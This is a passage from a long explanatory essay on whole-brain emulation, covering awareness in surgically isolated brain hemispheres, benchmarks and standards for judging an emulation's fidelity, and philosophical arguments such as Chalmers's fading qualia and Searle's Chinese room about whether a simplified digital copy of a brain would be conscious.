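In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) ask whether a piece of brain could be conscious while completely cut off from the world. They define an island of awareness as a conscious state that sensory input does not shape and that movement cannot express. Their candidates are brains kept alive outside the skull, organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells), and the cortex that surgeons disconnect in an operation called hemispherotomy.

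Hemispherotomy is an operation for severe epilepsy that drugs can't control, performed mostly on children. Surgeons cut the connections between the damaged half of the cortex and the rest of the brain but leave that half in the skull with its blood supply. This goes further than split-brain surgery, which separates the two halves of the cortex from each other but leaves both connected to the body. Patients still wake up, talk and describe their experiences using the connected half, so half a cortex is enough for consciousness if it still has the structures beneath it and a body. The isolated half can't report anything, so researchers have to judge its state from its activity.

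*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared scalp recordings of ten children before and after the operation. Surgery disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of a hemisphere in the other three. All the children were awake during the recordings, and the later recordings took place between seven months and three years after surgery. The isolated cortex produced large, slow waves at under two cycles a second, like those of deep sleep.

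The team's main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the power of brain waves falls as their frequency rises. With an exponent of −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and with −3, to an eighth. A more negative exponent usually goes with a lower level of consciousness. In all ten children, the exponent in the isolated cortex became more negative, reaching values typical of medium to deep non-REM sleep, while the connected side stayed close to normal waking values.

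The activity resembled sleep, but the slow waves were smaller and longer than in healthy sleeping children, and the isolated cortex produced no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster waves that depend on the thalamus. The operation had also cut the connected hemisphere off from the other half of the cortex, but its slow waves did not increase significantly. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the isolated cortex's slow waves came mainly from the loss of input from below the cortex. The Fugaku model includes the whole cortex but lacks most of this input.

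They consider the pattern consistent with absent or reduced awareness but are cautious, because people woken from non-REM sleep often say they were dreaming. In the studies they cite, people reported a dream after 12% to 45% of awakenings and no experience at all after 22% to 50%. Some people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are awake and conscious despite very strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes could also miss a small area with more wakeful activity.

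Brain scans suggest that an isolated hemisphere can keep some of its normal network activity. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, looked for a group of regions that become more active together when people daydream or remember. In eight isolated hemispheres with enough intact tissue, activity in these regions still rose and fell together much as it does in healthy people. The usual opposing activity in other regions was weaker, which Bauer and colleagues interpret as a sign that any consciousness in the hemisphere would be reduced. In an earlier study of two children, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, had also found preserved networks, in a pattern like that of minimally conscious patients.

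Bauer and colleagues treat this network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, so they claim only that the isolated hemispheres meet one requirement. Even that claim is open to dispute, because Colombo and colleagues point out that the network can survive in coma and general anaesthesia and can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences. If so, its presence is weak evidence either way, and the slow waves are better evidence, though they come from only ten children.

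Both teams recommend a more direct test, in which a magnetic pulse disturbs the cortex and electrodes record how complex the response is. Bayne and colleagues had also proposed measuring complexity. The title of GIGA's published reply, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, raises the worry that such measures might detect complexity without awareness.

Applying any of this to a computer model assumes that the pattern of activity matters more than the living tissue that produces it. Even then, today's partial models are worse candidates for awareness than an isolated hemisphere, which developed while connected to a body and the outside world and may still hold traces of what it learned. The Blue Brain and Fugaku models hold no such traces, because their wiring comes from averages and placement rules. If their activity looked awake, that would be weak evidence of awareness, because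 modellers choose the artificial input partly to make it look that way.

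## How would anyone measure how closely the model resembles the original?

Producing activity that looks like a waking brain's is one of the easier goals for a brain model. It falls in the middle of Sandberg and Bostrom's nine success criteria, which range from an inventory of brain parts to the survival of a person. The right-hand column below adds ways to check each one.

| Level | Success criterion | How someone could check it |
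|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list: all the objects at a given scale, with their properties and interactions | Laboratory measurements |
| 1b | Complete scan of one brain | Look for gaps and damage in the images |
| 2 | Brain database, which gives every object in the scan a counterpart in the model | Have independent teams trace the same tissue |
| 3 | Functional emulation, with basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or waking | Recordings from any members of the species |
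| 4 | Species-generic emulation, with the species' full range of behaviour and learning | Long tests of behaviour and learning |
| 5 | Individual emulation, more like the original brain than any other, with most of its memories and skills | Records of the original and of other individuals |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation, able to do a particular person's job, for example | A trial in the role |
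| 6b | Mind emulation, with the same kind of conscious experience | No agreed outside test |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation, a continuation of the original person | No outside test, because the answer depends on a theory of identity |

Sandberg and Bostrom thought the three criteria at level 6 were poorly understood and hard to turn into tests, so they concentrated on the first five levels. The exception is criterion 6a, which outsiders can judge. An emulation meets its strictest form if people who know the original person question both the person and the emulation and cannot tell whose answers are whose. But a language model trained on somebody's diary might also pass, so a model could meet 6a without reaching level 3.

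Fly researchers have more or less reached level 2. Shiu's fly model falls short of level 3 because it has no sleeping or waking state.

### The 2025 scales

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) rates models on eleven separate scales. Four cover what a model does: how complex its behaviour is, how much of a personality it has, how it copes with unfamiliar situations, and whether its learning lasts for seconds or years. The other seven cover what is inside the model. The minimum requirements below come from the report's website.

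| Dimension | Bottom of the scale | Top of the scale | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or invented | Complete, with verified synapses | Accurate map at the level of synapses |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Approximately all |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | Diverse |
| Plasticity | None | Connections grow and disappear | Not listed |
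| Neuron model | Units without spikes | Compartments | Point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | Not listed |
| Time resolution | No concept of time | Microseconds or faster | Timescale of spikes |

A minimal emulation therefore doesn't have to learn, although Sandberg and Bostrom required full learning capacity at level 4. The State of Brain Emulation Report's more demanding category, the "biologically faithful" emulation, adds detailed electrical modelling, non-neuronal cells and chemical signalling.

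Shiu's model comes close to the minimum, but its cells vary too little, differing only in whether they excite or inhibit. It includes about 91% of the fly brain's neurons, which meets the 90% threshold for a whole brain in the report's main text but not the 95% threshold on the website.

Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all of them, and some features were missing from every model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) summarises the results for 12 landmark simulations, and describes the modelling of connections as strong and the checking of behaviour as limited.

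These scores mostly measure which features a model includes. A model could have compartments, plasticity and several neuromodulators and still have the wrong value for every one of them. Checking those values requires comparing the model with a brain.

### Predicting neural activity

The most direct comparison is to record a brain, hide part of the recording and see whether a model can predict the hidden part. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of this kind. It uses a recording of 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish, made over about two hours while the fish saw nine kinds of visual display. The fish could move its tail but not its head, and the display responded to its attempts to swim.

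The microscope took one picture of the brain every 0.9 seconds. A model receives either 4 pictures or 256, which is about four minutes, and has to predict the next 32, or about half a minute. The score for a prediction $h$ steps ahead is the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MAE}_h = \frac{1}{|T|\,N}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\hat{A}^{\,t}_{h,n} - A^{\,t}_{h,n}\right|$$

$A$ is the recorded activity of neuron $n$, $\hat{A}$ is the prediction, $N$ is the number of neurons and $T$ is the set of starting times.

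Most models did better than assuming that each neuron would stay at its recent average. A second simple rule, which predicts each neuron's average response from earlier times the fish saw the same display, was harder to beat. When models received only 4 pictures and had to predict 32 steps ahead, just 53 of 120 runs beat this rule. Models given the longer history did not have this difficulty.

A good score is weak evidence of emulation. One of the simplest models to do well with the longer history predicts each neuron's activity from that neuron's own past activity. It contains no connections between neurons, and models that did combine information across neurons had no clear advantage. Errors also tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably helps the fish learn and remember, which are functions an upload would most need to preserve.

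The error measure can give a less realistic model a better score. Suppose a neuron is active in 20% of the pictures, at unpredictable moments, and activity is scored as 1 and silence as 0. A model that always predicts silence has an average error of 0.2. A more realistic model that is also active 20% of the time, but at its own random moments, has an average error of 0.32. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that the measure captures little about the overall distribution of activity, and suggest adding others. They also point out that brains are partly random, so even a perfect model would make errors, and nobody knows how large those would be.

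The same problem makes scores from other datasets hard to interpret. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an error below 0.02 for the next step, but its model predicts spike probabilities in different recordings, so the figure can't be compared with ZAPBench scores.

A later experiment shows how a model can predict well for the wrong reasons. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish so that they knew exactly how its circuit of 36 units worked. They had an AI system write and improve programs to predict the circuit's activity, a method that *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) had applied to ZAPBench.

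The best program's error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but the program did much worse when the fish saw a pattern of motion missing from the training data. It relied on spurious connections within one group of neurons, which acted as a kind of memory, instead of responding to signals from the eyes. When the team pushed the program's activity to an extreme and let it settle, the activity oscillated in a way the real circuit's did not.

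The team then gave the AI system information about which connections existed, but not how strong they were. The new program worked out which connections were excitatory, which were inhibitory, and their relative strengths. Its error in connectivity was more than 30 times smaller. This is encouraging for connectomics, although a real brain is far larger and noisier, and nobody can observe all of it.

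The experiment also produced the opposite mistake, in which a correct model fails. When the team withheld the visual input, the true circuit predicted activity less accurately than the recent-average rule, because the circuit's activity died away without that input. A perfect emulation could fail the same way if the experimenters had not recorded everything the animal sensed.

### Matching behaviour and interventions

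Behaviour is easier to observe than neural activity, and an upload would have to reproduce it. But behaviour alone can mislead, as with the digital sphinx, which walked like a fly despite having a worm's wiring. Easy surroundings add to the problem because if there is only one sensible thing to do at each moment, a script with the rule "if dusty, groom" will make the same choices as a fly. Harder tests would include conflicting needs, unfamiliar places and things the animal has to learn.

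The usual safeguard is to run the same model with shuffled wiring and check that it does worse. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, found that the result can depend on how the modeller sets the values that the wiring map does not specify. Liu modelled odour learning in the fly and shuffled the connections from the Kenyon cells to the neurons they drive. The real wiring outperformed the shuffled wiring by nine percentage points, even when each had its own best settings. But when Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from flies, the real wiring did nine points worse. With the mix of active cells that brain imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring did not learn at all, so the fault probably lay in the model rather than in the fly's wiring. Other results held whatever settings Liu chose, including that learning was better when reward and punishment signals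 stayed separate.

Interventions can reveal mistakes in a model that tests of its predictions and behaviour miss. Suppose neuron C drives both A and B, so that A and B are always active together. A model may wrongly treat A as the cause of B's activity and still predict B perfectly. If an experimenter silences A, B goes quiet in the model but stays active in the brain.

Interventions can also fail to reveal a model's errors. If two neurons can each do the same job, silencing one changes nothing, and a model that lacks both could agree with the animal for the wrong reason. A model can also score well by usually predicting no change, as would have been possible in Shiu's proboscis test. *FlyHack* (2026) tested explanations drawn from Lappalainen's model of fly vision and found that they depended on the intervention used and on which trained version of the model was examined. One successful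 silencing experiment is therefore limited evidence about the rest of the brain. An upload could be compared with very few such experiments, because doctors would have to perform them on the person before the scan.

### Standards for claiming an upload

After Eon Systems claimed in March 2026 to have uploaded a fly, Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* set out what such a claim should require. The foundation wants developers to test how closely the model corresponds to the animal, rather than how well it performs a task such as finding food. They should compare activity inside the model with a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. Carboncopies would look for the fly's internal compass, realistic changes between internal states, and an individual fly's memories or synaptic strengths. It also wants peer review, and open code and data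 that outsiders can audit.

Most of this is sensible, but Carboncopies also suggests scoring a model by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns and sequences as a living fly's. Taken literally, that test is too strict, because brains are noisy and even the living fly would not repeat its own spikes exactly. The demand for individual memories is fair for something called an upload, but nobody could check it for Eon's fly, because the fly that supplied the wiring died without anyone recording what it had learned.

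Other critics proposed a broader standard, under which an uploaded fly should respond to new situations as the original would have, for as long as anyone runs it, and neuroscientists should be able to experiment on it and trust the results to apply to real flies. Andregg, Eon's chief executive, has replied that uploading comes in levels. That may be true, but on his view Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and so is almost any model that uses wiring data.

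In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) of Carboncopies define fidelity as how closely a human emulation corresponds to the real person. They propose testing it at two levels. Tests of the network would compare measures such as firing rates, the gaps between spikes and how closely neurons synchronise. Tests of the person would cover memory, planning, language, movement and social skills, and would include questions about events in that person's life.

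A higher score is not necessarily better, since an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Linssen and Koene recommend testing soon after the upload, because life without a biological body would probably change someone's personality and goals, and examiners could mistake those changes for copying errors.

The tests would also help builders decide where to spend money. Halving the time step roughly doubles the computation. Storing each synapse's strength less precisely saves memory. More careful tracing finds synapses whose absence might erase or distort memories. Nobody knows which improvement matters most, but builders could run versions with different settings and see which test results change. Linssen and Koene expect people to make different choices, so several grades of emulation might be for sale.

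Some researchers consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient to show that a copy matches the original. Suppose a copy has lost 5% of its memories at random, and examiners ask about 20 past events. The chance that all 20 memories are intact, so that the examiners find nothing wrong, is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. With 100 questions, the chance falls below 1%, but examiners can only ask about events that someone else remembers or recorded.

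### How much error is fair?

People give different answers on different days, so a copy shouldn't be expected to match one day's results exactly. On any test, let $d$ be the difference between the copy and the original, $w$ the typical difference between the original on two different days, and $b$ the difference between the original and the most similar other person. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 roughly requires $d < b$. A stricter standard would be $d \le w$, meaning the copy differs from the original no more than the original typically differs from day to day.

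Suppose someone's average reaction time varies by 15 milliseconds between days, and the most similar other person is 60 milliseconds slower. A copy that is 40 milliseconds slower is closer to the original than any other person is, but it falls outside the original's day-to-day variation. A copy that is only 10 milliseconds slower falls within that variation, but it could still be inaccurate if it is slower every day. To detect this, examiners would need to repeat the tests on different days and compare averages.

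Activity in single neurons can change a great deal over time. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded from neurons in the smell cortex of mice for several weeks. A program trained on the first day to identify odours from these neurons did little better than chance after 32 days. A mouse's own brain would fail a test that required its neurons to respond as they had a month earlier. But this doesn't justify letting an emulation differ from the original as much in every other respect, because an animal can keep a memory while the neurons that respond to an odour change.

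Wiring differs between individuals too, but measurement errors can be almost as large as the differences. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) compared maps of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. The maps came from four flies, some of which had been mapped several times with different software or at different stages of proofreading. On the main measure, maps of different flies were 0.108 to 0.212 apart. Changing only the software that detects synapses moved one fly's map by 0.084 to 0.090, about 80% of the smallest difference between flies. On other measures, this percentage ranged from 56% to 115%.

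So two maps of the same fly can differ almost as much as maps of two different flies. The problem may be even worse, because the measured differences between flies also include measurement errors. But the software comparison covers one circuit in one fly, and one of the two programs is fairly old.

Yad and Nabila also trained networks with this wiring to remember a direction. The networks were accurate to within 2 degrees, but changing the strength of every connection by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. A living fly's synapses probably vary by more than that, so real circuits may have ways of correcting themselves that the networks lack. Training with added noise made the networks less fragile but also less precise. How much wiring error should be allowed in an emulation therefore depends on whether it includes the brain's ways of compensating for such errors.

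The State of Brain Emulation Report suggests recording and then scanning 5 to 20 insects to find out how much individuals differ, which it estimates would cost in the range of $10 million or more. University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a proposed scale that rates digital brains by the quality of the measurements behind them instead of the number of neurons. Such a scale would discourage builders from claiming to have copied an individual when their data can't distinguish that individual from others.

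For an upload, the most important question is whether a preserved brain contains enough information to recover memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern and strength of its connections, but they did not reach a consensus on which specific features matter. The median estimate of the chance of extracting any long-term memories from a static snapshot of brain structure was around 40%, and it was about the same for the chance that a preserved brain's structure could be enough to create a whole-brain emulation.

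These are opinions about something nobody has done, and an estimate of 40% mostly reflects uncertainty. An experiment would be more informative. One team could train animals on different tasks and preserve their brains, and a second team could try to work out from the scans alone what each animal had learned.

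## Would a simplified copy of a conscious brain still be conscious?

An emulation could pass every test of memory and behaviour and still leave people wondering whether it has any experiences. The best-known arguments that a copied brain would be conscious assume that the copy keeps everything important about how the brain is organised. Real emulations leave out many details, and nobody knows which details are important, so it is unclear whether these arguments apply to them.

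### Functionalism

Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays in a system. Injury causes pain, for example, and pain causes distress, a wish for relief and efforts to protect the injured part. To a functionalist, anything that plays this whole role is pain, just as anything that pumps blood around a body is a heart, whether it is made of muscle or plastic. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different materials can support the same mental state. This idea was a premise in early arguments for functionalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*.

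Computational functionalism adds that the role is a computational one, so a computer running the right program would have the same mental states as the brain. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, break this view into three claims, any of which could be false:

- A program could in principle calculate the brain's relevant activity. Most scientists expect so, because the brain obeys physical laws that computers can approximate, but the physicist Roger Penrose has argued that consciousness depends on physics no computer can calculate.
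- Some computer that people could actually build would be able to run the program. If brain activity depended on quantum effects among many particles, for example, the cost could grow exponentially and put this out of reach.
- The program preserves whatever functional organisation mental states depend on.

A simplified emulation is easier to run but less certain to preserve the right organisation. Feng's human-scale simulation, for example, saved computer memory by using random synapses instead of any brain's actual wiring.

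### Replacing neurons one at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defends the principle of organisational invariance. It holds that if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences, whatever it is made of. A description of functional organisation lists the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input.

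His first argument imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips. The first chip detects the electrical and chemical signals arriving from neighbouring cells, calculates what the old neuron would have done, and produces the same signals in response. When the surgeons replace a neuron next to it, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, with no chemistry between them. After about 86 billion replacements no neurons remain, and the person has talked and acted normally throughout. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red, and the argument about them runs as follows:

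1. Suppose that functional organisation is not enough for consciousness. Then the all-silicon system at the end, which Chalmers calls Robot, could have the person's organisation but no experiences.
2. A series of tiny changes, each preserving the organisation, leads from the person to Robot.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, would turn vivid experience into none. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
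5. If it faded, someone in the middle of the series would have weak experiences but believe they were vivid.
6. A conscious person who is thinking clearly would not be so badly wrong about their own experience.
7. So Robot is probably conscious after all.

Chalmers imagines the person in the middle, Joe, at a basketball game. Joe sees faded pink where he once saw bright red, and hears a distant rumble instead of a roaring crowd. But he still admires the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, because his brain's organisation hasn't changed and so his judgements haven't either.

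John Searle, a critic of functionalism, had suggested that someone in Joe's position might realize with horror that he was going blind, yet hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in Joe's brain for this thought to occur, since the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before.

People can be very wrong about their experience. Some patients with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers thinks they differ from Joe because their reasoning is impaired and his is not. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's introspection is failing completely, so calling him unimpaired just because his organisation is normal assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

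Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, rejects the choice between vanishing and fading. If someone replaced the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time, at some point it would be unclear whether the statue still counted as a bronze, but it would never become a bronze of anybody else. Similarly, if an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole living brain, then halfway through the surgery it may be unclear whether Joe still has his original vivid experience, but clear that he has no other. He would then never have a faded experience that he mistakes for a vivid one.

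This reply requires borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers doubts exist. It also requires each part of an experience to depend on the whole. Otherwise, surgeons who replaced only Joe's visual neurons would leave him conscious but blind, and unaware that he was blind. Mogensen shows that people who think consciousness needs living neurons can consistently keep that view, but doesn't try to show that they are right.

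### Switching between two circuits

Chalmers's second argument is meant to rule out the possibility that Robot is conscious but sees blue where the person saw red. He divides the surgery into ten stages, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Nobody could get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference. In the thought experiment, surgeons then build a silicon version of that tenth, install it beside the living tissue and add a switch between the two.

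Each flip of the switch should change the colour the person sees, so the qualia "dance" back and forth. But the brain's organisation is the same in both positions, so the person notices nothing, even while paying full attention. Chalmers finds this so hard to believe that he concludes the colour would not change.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, finds it much less absurd that someone could fail to notice a real change in their experience. If the replaced part sends exactly the same signals to the front of the brain, introspection could easily miss the change. Chalmers predicts that a volunteer would report seeing steady red, and thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute. But the evidence would be weak, because the volunteer would give the same report whether or not the colour they experienced had changed. Mogensen notes that Chalmers now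 considers the fading argument the stronger of the two.

The switch also requires both circuits to run at the same speed. Lu's simulation took more than a minute to produce one second of brain activity, so no part of it could replace living tissue. Chalmers suggests imagining the experiment on a slowed-down brain. He accepts that this leaves open whether speed affects experience, but thinks it would be arbitrary if speed were the only thing that could.

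### Where real emulations fall outside the arguments

Both arguments apply only to a copy that keeps the brain's functional organisation in enough detail to determine its behaviour, including what it would do in situations that never arise. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough, but says the surgeons would have to replace glia too if they play a significant role. He writes that the principle "does not even come into play" if a silicon system does not duplicate the organisation.

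The alterations in real emulations can easily break this condition. A copy with fixed synapses might answer a question as the original would but could not learn anything lasting from the conversation. A copy without neuromodulators might never become drowsy, or more alert when frightened. Wrong guesses about synaptic strengths could change a copy's choices. Random errors smaller than the brain's own noise are probably harmless, as long as they leave the probability of each response about the same.

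An altered copy could still be conscious. Organisational invariance means that systems with the same organisation have the same experience. It doesn't imply that every change in organisation removes consciousness. One way to apply the principle to an altered copy is to imagine a living brain with the same alteration. If that brain would be conscious, an accurate emulation of it should be too.

Some people with damage to the hippocampus cannot form lasting memories of events, but nobody doubts that they are conscious. This suggests that an emulation could lose much of its long-term plasticity without losing consciousness. Leaving out neuromodulators is riskier, because damage to the brainstem areas that supply several of them can cause coma. A modeller might avoid this by fixing the neurons' settings at their waking values. Other alterations cannot be compared with any living brain. For example,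 Shiu's fly model makes every synapse equally strong, which is not true of any animal.

### Which grain matters?

Chandaria and colleagues describe choosing the grain as a search for the critical level, the coarsest description of a system that still includes everything relevant to consciousness. A coarser description would fail to distinguish a conscious system from an unconscious one, while a finer one would add differences that have no effect on experience. Scale separation is a separate question, about how much detail a model needs to predict what the brain will do next. A model might need to include ion channels to predict spikes accurately even if consciousness depended only on the spikes.

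| Model | What it preserves | What it loses | Finest parts it could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartment model | Neurons, connections and interactions between nearby synapses | Most of the chemistry inside and around cells | Branches of a neuron |
| Point-neuron model | Neurons, connections and some effects of timing | Cell shape and local events in the dendrites | Whole neurons, if the dendrites add little |
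| Region replaced by a trained network | Signals entering and leaving the region | The region's own neurons, connections and feedback loops | Whole regions |

A point neuron is usually not an adequate substitute for the chip in Chalmers's argument. The chip has to respond to every combination of inputs as the original cell would, while a point neuron ignores where on the cell they arrive. A brain built from point neurons could therefore have the right number of parts and the right connections, but the wrong rules for how each part responds to its inputs. Beniaguev's networks come closer because each was trained to reproduce the output of a detailed neuron model, but they reproduced only the voltage and spikes at the cell body. Some dendrites release transmitter after local spikes that rarely affect the cell body, and these networks would miss that output.

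Replacing a whole region is a much bigger step. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes a person called Blocky, who has an enormous set of spreadsheets in place of a visual cortex. The spreadsheets list the right output for every possible history of inputs, so the rest of the brain receives the same signals a visual cortex would have sent. Blocky behaves normally, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a copy is too coarse-grained.

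Pelczar argues that Blocky would see just as other people do. He thinks beliefs depend only on how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, so switching between the cortex and the spreadsheets could not change what Blocky believes about his own experience. If Blocky would notice any large change in that experience, then no such change occurs. Most functionalists would disagree, because they think the processing between input and output matters. They can point out that the switch changes the organisation, unlike the one in Chalmers's version. But Blocky still wouldn't report any difference, so they have to accept that someone's experience could change dramatically without the person mentioning it. That makes it harder to insist that Joe would notice his experience fading.

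*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) proposes a stricter way to choose the level of detail. Researchers have to find the relevant organisation in the system's own dynamics and test it by intervening, rather than choose a convenient description. In a brain, they might disturb single dendrites and see whether the effects spread or die out within the cell. Such experiments could show which parts work as units, though not that consciousness depends on those units.

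### What the main theories would require

Scientific theories of consciousness give more specific advice about what to keep. Three of the best-known fit computational functionalism:

- **Global workspace theory** holds that many specialised processes run unconsciously and compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winning information to all of them. A copy would have to keep the competition and the broadcast. It could probably replace the inside of a specialised process, such as early vision, with something simpler.
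- **Recurrent processing theory** holds that experience arises when higher areas of the cortex send signals back to lower ones. A copy would have to keep these loops. If a trained network in place of the visual cortex passed signals only forwards, visual experience would disappear even if every output was correct.
- **Higher-order theories** hold that a state such as seeing an apple is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. A copy would have to keep the circuits that monitor other circuits. Without them, it might react to an apple without any experience of seeing it.

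These theories can disagree about the same model. Recurrent processing theory holds that local loops are enough for experience, so an emulation of the visual cortex alone might have some. Under global workspace theory, that emulation would have none if it had nowhere to broadcast its information.

None of the three theories includes ion channels, dendrites or glia, so each would in principle allow drastic simplification. But a copy would need the right activity as well as the right connections. The isolated hemispheres that Colombo's team studied kept many of their internal loops but still produced slow waves like those of deep sleep. The theories are also vague about amounts. Chandaria and colleagues point out that feedback loops occur throughout the brain, including in circuits that seem unrelated to consciousness, and that it is unclear why only some loops would matter for consciousness.

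Other functionalists think consciousness also depends on how an organism keeps itself alive, for example by regulating its energy and temperature. On this view, an emulation with a crude substitute for the body would lack something consciousness needs, however accurate its brain. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, goes further and ties consciousness to being a living organism, which would count against any digital copy being conscious.

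### Neurons with too many jobs

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) doubts that anything except living tissue could have a brain's functional organisation. Neurons do much more than send spikes, and evolution has thoroughly mixed the brain's information processing with its metabolism. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between neurons and glia. Dopamine affects both cognitive control and blood flow. Nitric oxide is a gas that spreads through tissue without using synapses. In fruit flies, glial cells called astrocytes help control startle responses and movement in response to chemicals.

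A chip that only received and sent spikes would do just one of a neuron's jobs. To do the rest, it would have to release and detect the same chemicals, change with experience, and do everything at the right speed. Each extra job rules out more materials, until perhaps only a living cell could do them all. Cao's argument is compatible with organisational invariance, the principle that two systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. But if the argument is right, no silicon system would have the same organisation as a brain.

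This is a serious problem for surgeons putting chips among living cells, but less clearly one for a complete emulation, where the neighbouring cells are also simulated and a program can represent nitric oxide as a set of concentrations. Cao would probably object to the amount of computation required, since simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount. A modeller can avoid that computation by summarising the chemistry, but then has to show that the summary leaves out nothing important.

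Functionalists can reply that only some of what a neuron does affects the mind. Neurons repair themselves and dispose of waste, but an emulation doesn't need to copy these processes unless they affect how neurons handle information. Even processes that do affect the mind may not be necessary for consciousness. Caffeine makes people more alert by blocking receptors for adenosine, one of the brain's chemical signals, but people are conscious with or without caffeine. An emulation that left out adenosine might likewise have somewhat different experiences rather than none.

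Living brains also keep working while their molecules and cells change, which suggests that a larger pattern is what matters. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta compares such patterns to the spiral of a tornado, which persists while the air moving through it changes. Cao is less confident that such patterns could exist in other materials, but is optimistic about copying narrow abilities under restricted conditions. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel accepts that some low-level process such as metabolism might enable abilities that ordinary computers will never have in practice, but he considers this speculative.

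The functionalist reply is partly persuasive, because it is hard to believe that every chemical reaction in a neuron contributes to experience. But it doesn't identify which functions do, and anyone building a simplified emulation needs to know which ones to preserve.

### A nation organised like a brain

Block's best-known objection to functionalism, from the 1970s, is that a system could have the right organisation and still seem to have no experience. He imagined the people of China each doing the job of a neuron, passing messages by radio and together controlling a body. Functionalism seems to imply that this system could feel pain, in addition to whatever its members feel. Block found this bizarre, and many people agree.

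Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for a mass of neurons to be conscious, yet it is. He also extends the replacement argument to this case by imagining that surgeons replace each neuron with a tiny person who does the same job. Anyone who thinks consciousness would be lost has to explain what happens to someone like Joe partway through. The tiny people could then take over each other's jobs, keeping written records of every neuron's state, until one person did all the work. Chalmers thinks the system as a whole would still be conscious, though the one remaining person would not have the system's experiences. Some readers will take this conclusion as a reason to reject the argument.

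Cao's view suggests instead that such systems could never have a brain's organisation. For example, China's 1.4 billion people would each have to handle about 60 neurons, with thousands of synapses per neuron, and their radio messages would take seconds where a synapse takes milliseconds. In practice, they could manage only a very slow and heavily simplified copy of a brain, so doubts about whether it would be conscious are not much evidence against functionalism.

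## Does it matter that the copy runs on digital hardware?

Suppose an emulation left out nothing that affects how a person's brain works, so that it behaved exactly as the person would. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think it would still have no experiences, because turning a brain into software changes more than its level of detail. They disagree about what else changes, and so about whether an emulation on different hardware could have experiences.

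### Searle's water pipes

In 1980 Searle imagined a man locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. The man knows no Chinese, but by following the rules he writes answers that a native speaker would accept. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man runs one and still doesn't understand Chinese.

One reply imagined a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. If she understands the story, the reply went, the computer must too. Searle responded by replacing the computer with water pipes. The man now turns valves, each connection between pipes stands for a synapse, and the right sequence of valves produces the right answer in Chinese. Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He also thought that treating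 them as a single system didn't help, because the man could in principle memorise the pipes, do all the "firing" in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

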